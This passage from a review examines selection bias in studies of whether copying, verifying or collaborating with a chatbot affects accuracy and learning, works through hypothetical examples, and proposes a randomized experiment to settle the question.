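Most researchers who compared copying, verifying and collaborating let people choose which to do. A skilled reasoner may check the chatbot's answers because checking comes easily to her, and score well because of her skill rather than the checking. Motivation, trust in AI and the difficulty of the question can also affect both what people do and how many answers they get right. Copiers and verifiers may therefore score differently even if the pattern of use has no effect on accuracy, a problem statisticians call selection.

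### A gap without an effect

Suppose 200 people take a 20-question test with a chatbot. Half are strong reasoners who get 16 right, and half are weaker reasoners who get 12 right, however they use the chatbot. The weaker reasoners copy more often.

| | Strong reasoners | Weaker reasoners | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 30 | 70 | 13.2 |
| Verify | 70 | 30 | 14.8 |

The verifiers score 1.6 points higher, although switching methods would not raise anyone's score. If people had been assigned at random to copy or verify, both groups would have averaged about 14.

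Researchers often try to account for prior differences between users by comparing people who did equally well on an earlier test, but this comparison is only as accurate as the test. If the test misclassifies 20 of every 100 people, copiers and verifiers with the same test result still differ by 1.1 points, so the adjustment removes only about a third of a gap that is entirely due to selection.

Selection can also hide a real effect. If verifying lowered people's scores by a point but stronger reasoners preferred it, the two groups might score about the same, as they did on the law school test.

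Comparing a person's copied answers with their verified ones doesn't solve the problem either, because people may copy more often when a question is hard. Suppose Milo gets 90 percent of easy questions and 50 percent of hard ones right, whether he copies or verifies. If he copies on two of ten easy questions and eight of ten hard ones, and verifies the rest, 58 percent of his copied answers will be right and 82 percent of his verified ones.

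### Which people copy

Shaw and Nave measured three traits that could produce this kind of selection. After the reasoning problems, participants rated their trust in AI and their need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. They also took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

The table shows how the odds of each behaviour change when a trait is one standard deviation higher. A value of 2 means the odds double, and 0.5 means they halve.

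| Trait | Opened the chat (first experiment) | Accepted a wrong reply (first experiment) | Accepted a wrong reply instead of correcting it (all experiments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 1.64 | 3.47 | 4.36 |
| Need for cognition | 0.65 | 0.74 (could be chance) | 0.46 |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.70 (could be chance) | 0.23 | 0.37 |

Trust in AI is the most consistent predictor of how people use the chatbot. Fluid intelligence seems to matter more for what people do when the chatbot is wrong than for whether they consult it. In the second experiment, people who opened the chat at least twice trusted AI more than people who opened it once or never, but the two groups scored almost the same on the intelligence test (6.12 and 6.16 out of 13).

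Fluid intelligence also didn't predict how often people followed the chatbot in that experiment. But the analysis combined right and wrong replies. Good reasoners should follow more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones, and these differences could cancel out in the combined figure.

People with higher fluid intelligence accept fewer wrong replies and would probably solve more of the problems alone, so selection could explain some of the link between pattern of use and accuracy. That link is partly built into the last column, because a person counts as correcting the chatbot only if they reach the right answer. The trust result has a different weakness, which is that people rated their trust after the task, and having just accepted several replies may have led them to report more of it.

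Shaw and Nave decided at random when the chatbot would be wrong, so none of this undermines their main finding that wrong replies lowered accuracy. It does matter when someone uses their data to argue that using the chatbot more carefully would have protected the people who surrendered.

In the course trial, students' backgrounds also predicted how they used the chatbot. Yi and colleagues found that in game theory, each step up in university ranking made a student about 17 percentage points more likely to try the problems first, verify or correct. To test whether this explained why better-prepared students did better on the exam, they added the pattern of use to their statistical model. The advantage linked to prior knowledge shrank by 19 percent in game theory and 32 percent in Python. They conclude that the way students use AI is a "key pathway" from background to results.

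The advantage could shrink like this even if the pattern had no effect. In the 200-person example, people whom the imperfect test labels as strong score 2.4 points more than those it labels as weak. Comparing only people with the same pattern reduces that advantage by 11 percent, to 2.1 points, because the pattern reflects some of the skill that the test missed. Some of the reduction in the course trial may have the same cause.

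### Changing the price of help

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* tried to avoid selection bias in its logic-puzzle experiment by randomly varying the price of help. The 124 participants had to put six objects in the right order using five rules. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without access to help, then alone again.

A solved puzzle was worth one point. Each request for help revealed the position of one object and reduced the score by 0.1 or 0.18 points. The gain in the table is the increase in correctly placed objects per minute from the first phase to the last.

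| Group | People | Average requests | Gain | Seconds per puzzle in the last phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 42 | – | 1.95 | 92 |
| Expensive help | 39 | 3.33 | 1.66 | 87 |
| Cheap help | 43 | 6.67 | 1.32 | 112 |

If price affected learning only through the number of requests, the last two rows would give a causal estimate. People with cheap help made 3.34 more requests and gained 0.34 less, so each extra request would reduce the gain by about 0.1 objects per minute.

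That estimate is very uncertain. The researchers tested only for differences in the direction they expected, and used a lenient standard. If differences in either direction count, chance would produce a gap in requests this large about one time in seven, and a difference in gains like the one between cheap help and no help about one time in five. The clearest result is that people who'd had cheap help were slower in the last phase, though they placed as many objects correctly.

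About 40 percent of the people who could ask for help never did, which makes any effect of price harder to detect. The researchers also found that people who worked longer before asking for help improved more, while the number of requests made no difference. But people chose how long to work alone, so those who waited longer may already have differed in ways that led them to improve more.

The experiment also provides little evidence about copying. Each request revealed one position out of six, which is closer to a hint than a full answer. The help was always correct, so verifying it could not have improved a score.

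### Changing what the assistant does

Among the experiments in Fan's review, three randomly assigned the kind of assistance, but none assigned how much of the thinking people actually did.

One of the three, with about 1,000 high school mathematics students, is the largest test of whether hints work better than answers. Compared with students who had no AI, those with a standard GPT-4 assistant did 48 percent better on practice problems but 17 percent worse on a later exam taken without AI. Students whose assistant gave hints instead of solutions did 127 percent better in practice and had no clear loss on the exam. But Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, point out that the researchers had also modified the hint-giving assistant to make fewer errors, so the better result could come from the hints, the accuracy or both.

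A much smaller experiment assigned three ChatGPT modes that sound like patterns of use. Khurana and Liew (2026), in *An exploratory behavioral and electroencephalographic study of artificial intelligence-assisted learning modes*, gave 48 high school students in Texas two short quizzes with mathematics, writing and open-ended questions. Standard instructions made ChatGPT act as a tutor (guiding questions but no final answer), a collaborator (an explanation and the answer) or a solver (the answer alone). Each student used all three modes, in one of three randomly assigned orders.

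Khurana and Liew observed how long students waited before using the chatbot, how often they paused and how many signs of stress they showed, such as fidgeting or sighing. They also recorded brain activity with a headband. Students tried less on their own in solver mode, although more than three seconds of thinking or writing counted as a clear attempt. They paused most and showed the most signs of stress in tutor mode. The brain recordings showed no clear differences.

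This is evidence that a chatbot's instructions can change what people do, at least for a few minutes. It doesn't show which mode makes people more accurate, because Khurana and Liew report no scores by mode. The modes also describe the chatbot's behaviour more than the student's. In collaborator mode, ChatGPT gave the final answer, so a student could copy it. Students were not asked to verify anything in any mode.

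It is also unclear how well the rotation worked. The paper reports 12 students in each of the three orders, which totals 36, not 48. One chart pairs tutor mode with mathematics, collaborator mode with writing and solver mode with the open-ended questions. If that was the usual pairing, students may have paused more in tutor mode because they were doing mathematics.

### Changing when the chatbot is available

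*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) came closer to assigning people to verify. Its 393 participants read a set of documents, some more trustworthy than others, and wrote an essay justifying a decision about a civic problem. The researchers randomly gave them either 10 or 30 minutes, and access to a chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

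People who had the chatbot only for the last third of their time had to start on their own, much as a verifier does. With 30 minutes, people who began without the chatbot wrote better essays than those who had it from the start. With 10 minutes, those who had it from the start wrote better essays. Time pressure can therefore change which approach works better, and may also change which one people choose.

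The people who began without the chatbot include some who never got it, and those people also did better with 30 minutes than people who had it from the start. The benefit may therefore come from working alone, and checking may add little or nothing. People given the chatbot late could also have used it to polish their writing instead of checking their reasoning. Graders scored the essays mainly on their arguments, so the results may not apply to questions with one right answer.

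When participants rated their own critical thinking afterwards, the groups hardly differed. Zhi and colleagues take this as a sign that self-assessment is a poor way to detect how a chatbot affects people's performance.

### Outages and programming contests

Outside the laboratory, chance sometimes determines when students can use a chatbot. Lehmann and colleagues followed 113 students in two graduate programming courses in the Netherlands in spring 2023, when ChatGPT was sometimes down. An outage prevents both motivated and unmotivated students from copying its answers, so it can help separate the effect of copying from differences between students who copy and those who don't.

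The researchers couldn't see who had used ChatGPT, so they generated 50 ChatGPT solutions to each homework question and treated a close match with a student's code as a sign of use. They found that students who relied more on ChatGPT's solutions learned less over the course. But they measured learning by grades on later homework, for which students could use ChatGPT again, and the average grade was already 95 percent. Similar code is also weak evidence of copying when a short exercise has one obvious solution.

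*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) has a better measure of unaided performance but no random assignment. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest website, from 2018 to 2025, and linked some of them to the finals of two international contests where people compete in person without AI.

Yao couldn't observe AI use either, so he looked for three signs of it in people's practice records: solving more problems at the first attempt, needing fewer attempts per problem and making fewer quick retries after a mistake.

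Among users who had not reached either contest, those with stronger signs of AI use improved less. Users whose signs were one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points, when the average gain was 300. Among users who had reached a contest, there was no clear relationship.

Yao also examined results from one of the finals, a university contest for teams of three. Among people who had started competing after AI coding tools appeared, those whose practice showed a larger shift towards signs of AI use tended to be in higher-scoring teams. Each standard deviation of shift was associated with about a tenth of a problem more, and teams solved about five problems. Chance would produce a relationship this strong about one time in 18.

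Yao's explanation is that people can use AI to replace practice or to support it. The qualifying rounds ban AI, so they remove most people who let it replace practice. Among those who remain, greater use of AI would then mostly support practice.

The data fit this explanation, but selection could produce the same result even if AI didn't help the finalists. A programmer who let AI do much of the practice and still qualified may already have been unusually talented. Yao adjusts for earlier ratings, which should account for some of the difference in talent but probably not all.

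The signs of AI use are uncertain too. Practice habits did not change abruptly when ChatGPT came out. Newer users' advantage in first-attempt success over people who had started years earlier was largest on difficult problems, where AI was weak, and they had no advantage on the easiest ones. When Yao included less active users, stronger signs of AI use were associated with smaller rating gains even among people who had reached a contest. He calls the difference between the two groups suggestive.

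### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would randomly assign people to copy, verify or collaborate. People in the copying group would see the chatbot's answer and submit it. Those in the verifying group would enter their own answer before seeing the chatbot's, and could then change it. In the collaborating group, the chatbot would wait for the person to propose a step before adding one of its own. A fourth group would work without a chatbot.

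By the break-even rule, the best pattern depends on the chatbot's accuracy, so the researchers would have to vary that too. Suppose verifiers end up right on 90 percent of the questions the chatbot gets right and 40 percent of those it gets wrong. These would be the scores on 20 questions:

| Chatbot's accuracy | Copying | Verifying |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 | 14 |
| 80% | 16 | 16 |
| 95% | 19 | 17.5 |

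An experiment that tests only one level of chatbot accuracy could favour verifying, copying or neither, even if verifiers check equally well at every level. Real verifiers may also become less watchful as the chatbot improves, which is another reason to test several levels. The wrong answers should be mistakes that a model actually made, because invented ones may be easier or harder to spot.

Everyone would take a test without AI before the main task. After the main task, they would rate their confidence in each answer and estimate their score. Although the copying group's actual score would be known in advance because it equals the chatbot's, comparing its estimated score with the other groups' estimates would show whether collaborating makes people more optimistic.

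Testing people a week later on new questions, without the chatbot, would show what they had learned. Fan proposes a similar experiment on learning that would randomly assign people to receive answers, hints, feedback on their own attempt or an evaluation of it. It would include both beginners and more skilled people, because beginners may struggle when an assistant leaves too much of the work to them.

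Besides the people assigned to copy or to verify, the study should include a group who choose for themselves. If the two assigned groups did equally well on the later test, but people who chose to copy did worse than those who chose to verify, differences between the people would explain the gap. If the gap between the assigned groups was as large as the gap between the self-chosen ones, the pattern of use would probably be responsible.

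If scores vary about as much as they did on the law school test, detecting a difference of one point out of 20 would take roughly 130 people per group. Testing three patterns at three levels of accuracy, plus a group without a chatbot, would require ten groups, or about 1,300 people. The free-choice group would have to be larger than the others because its members would split among several patterns.

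Some people would not follow their instructions. Someone in the verifying group might type any first answer just to see the reply, and someone told to copy might solve the problem in their head. Researchers should therefore compare the groups as assigned, since dropping the people who disobeyed would reintroduce selection bias. If the verifiers' first answers were much worse than those of people working without a chatbot, many verifiers were probably just waiting for the reply.
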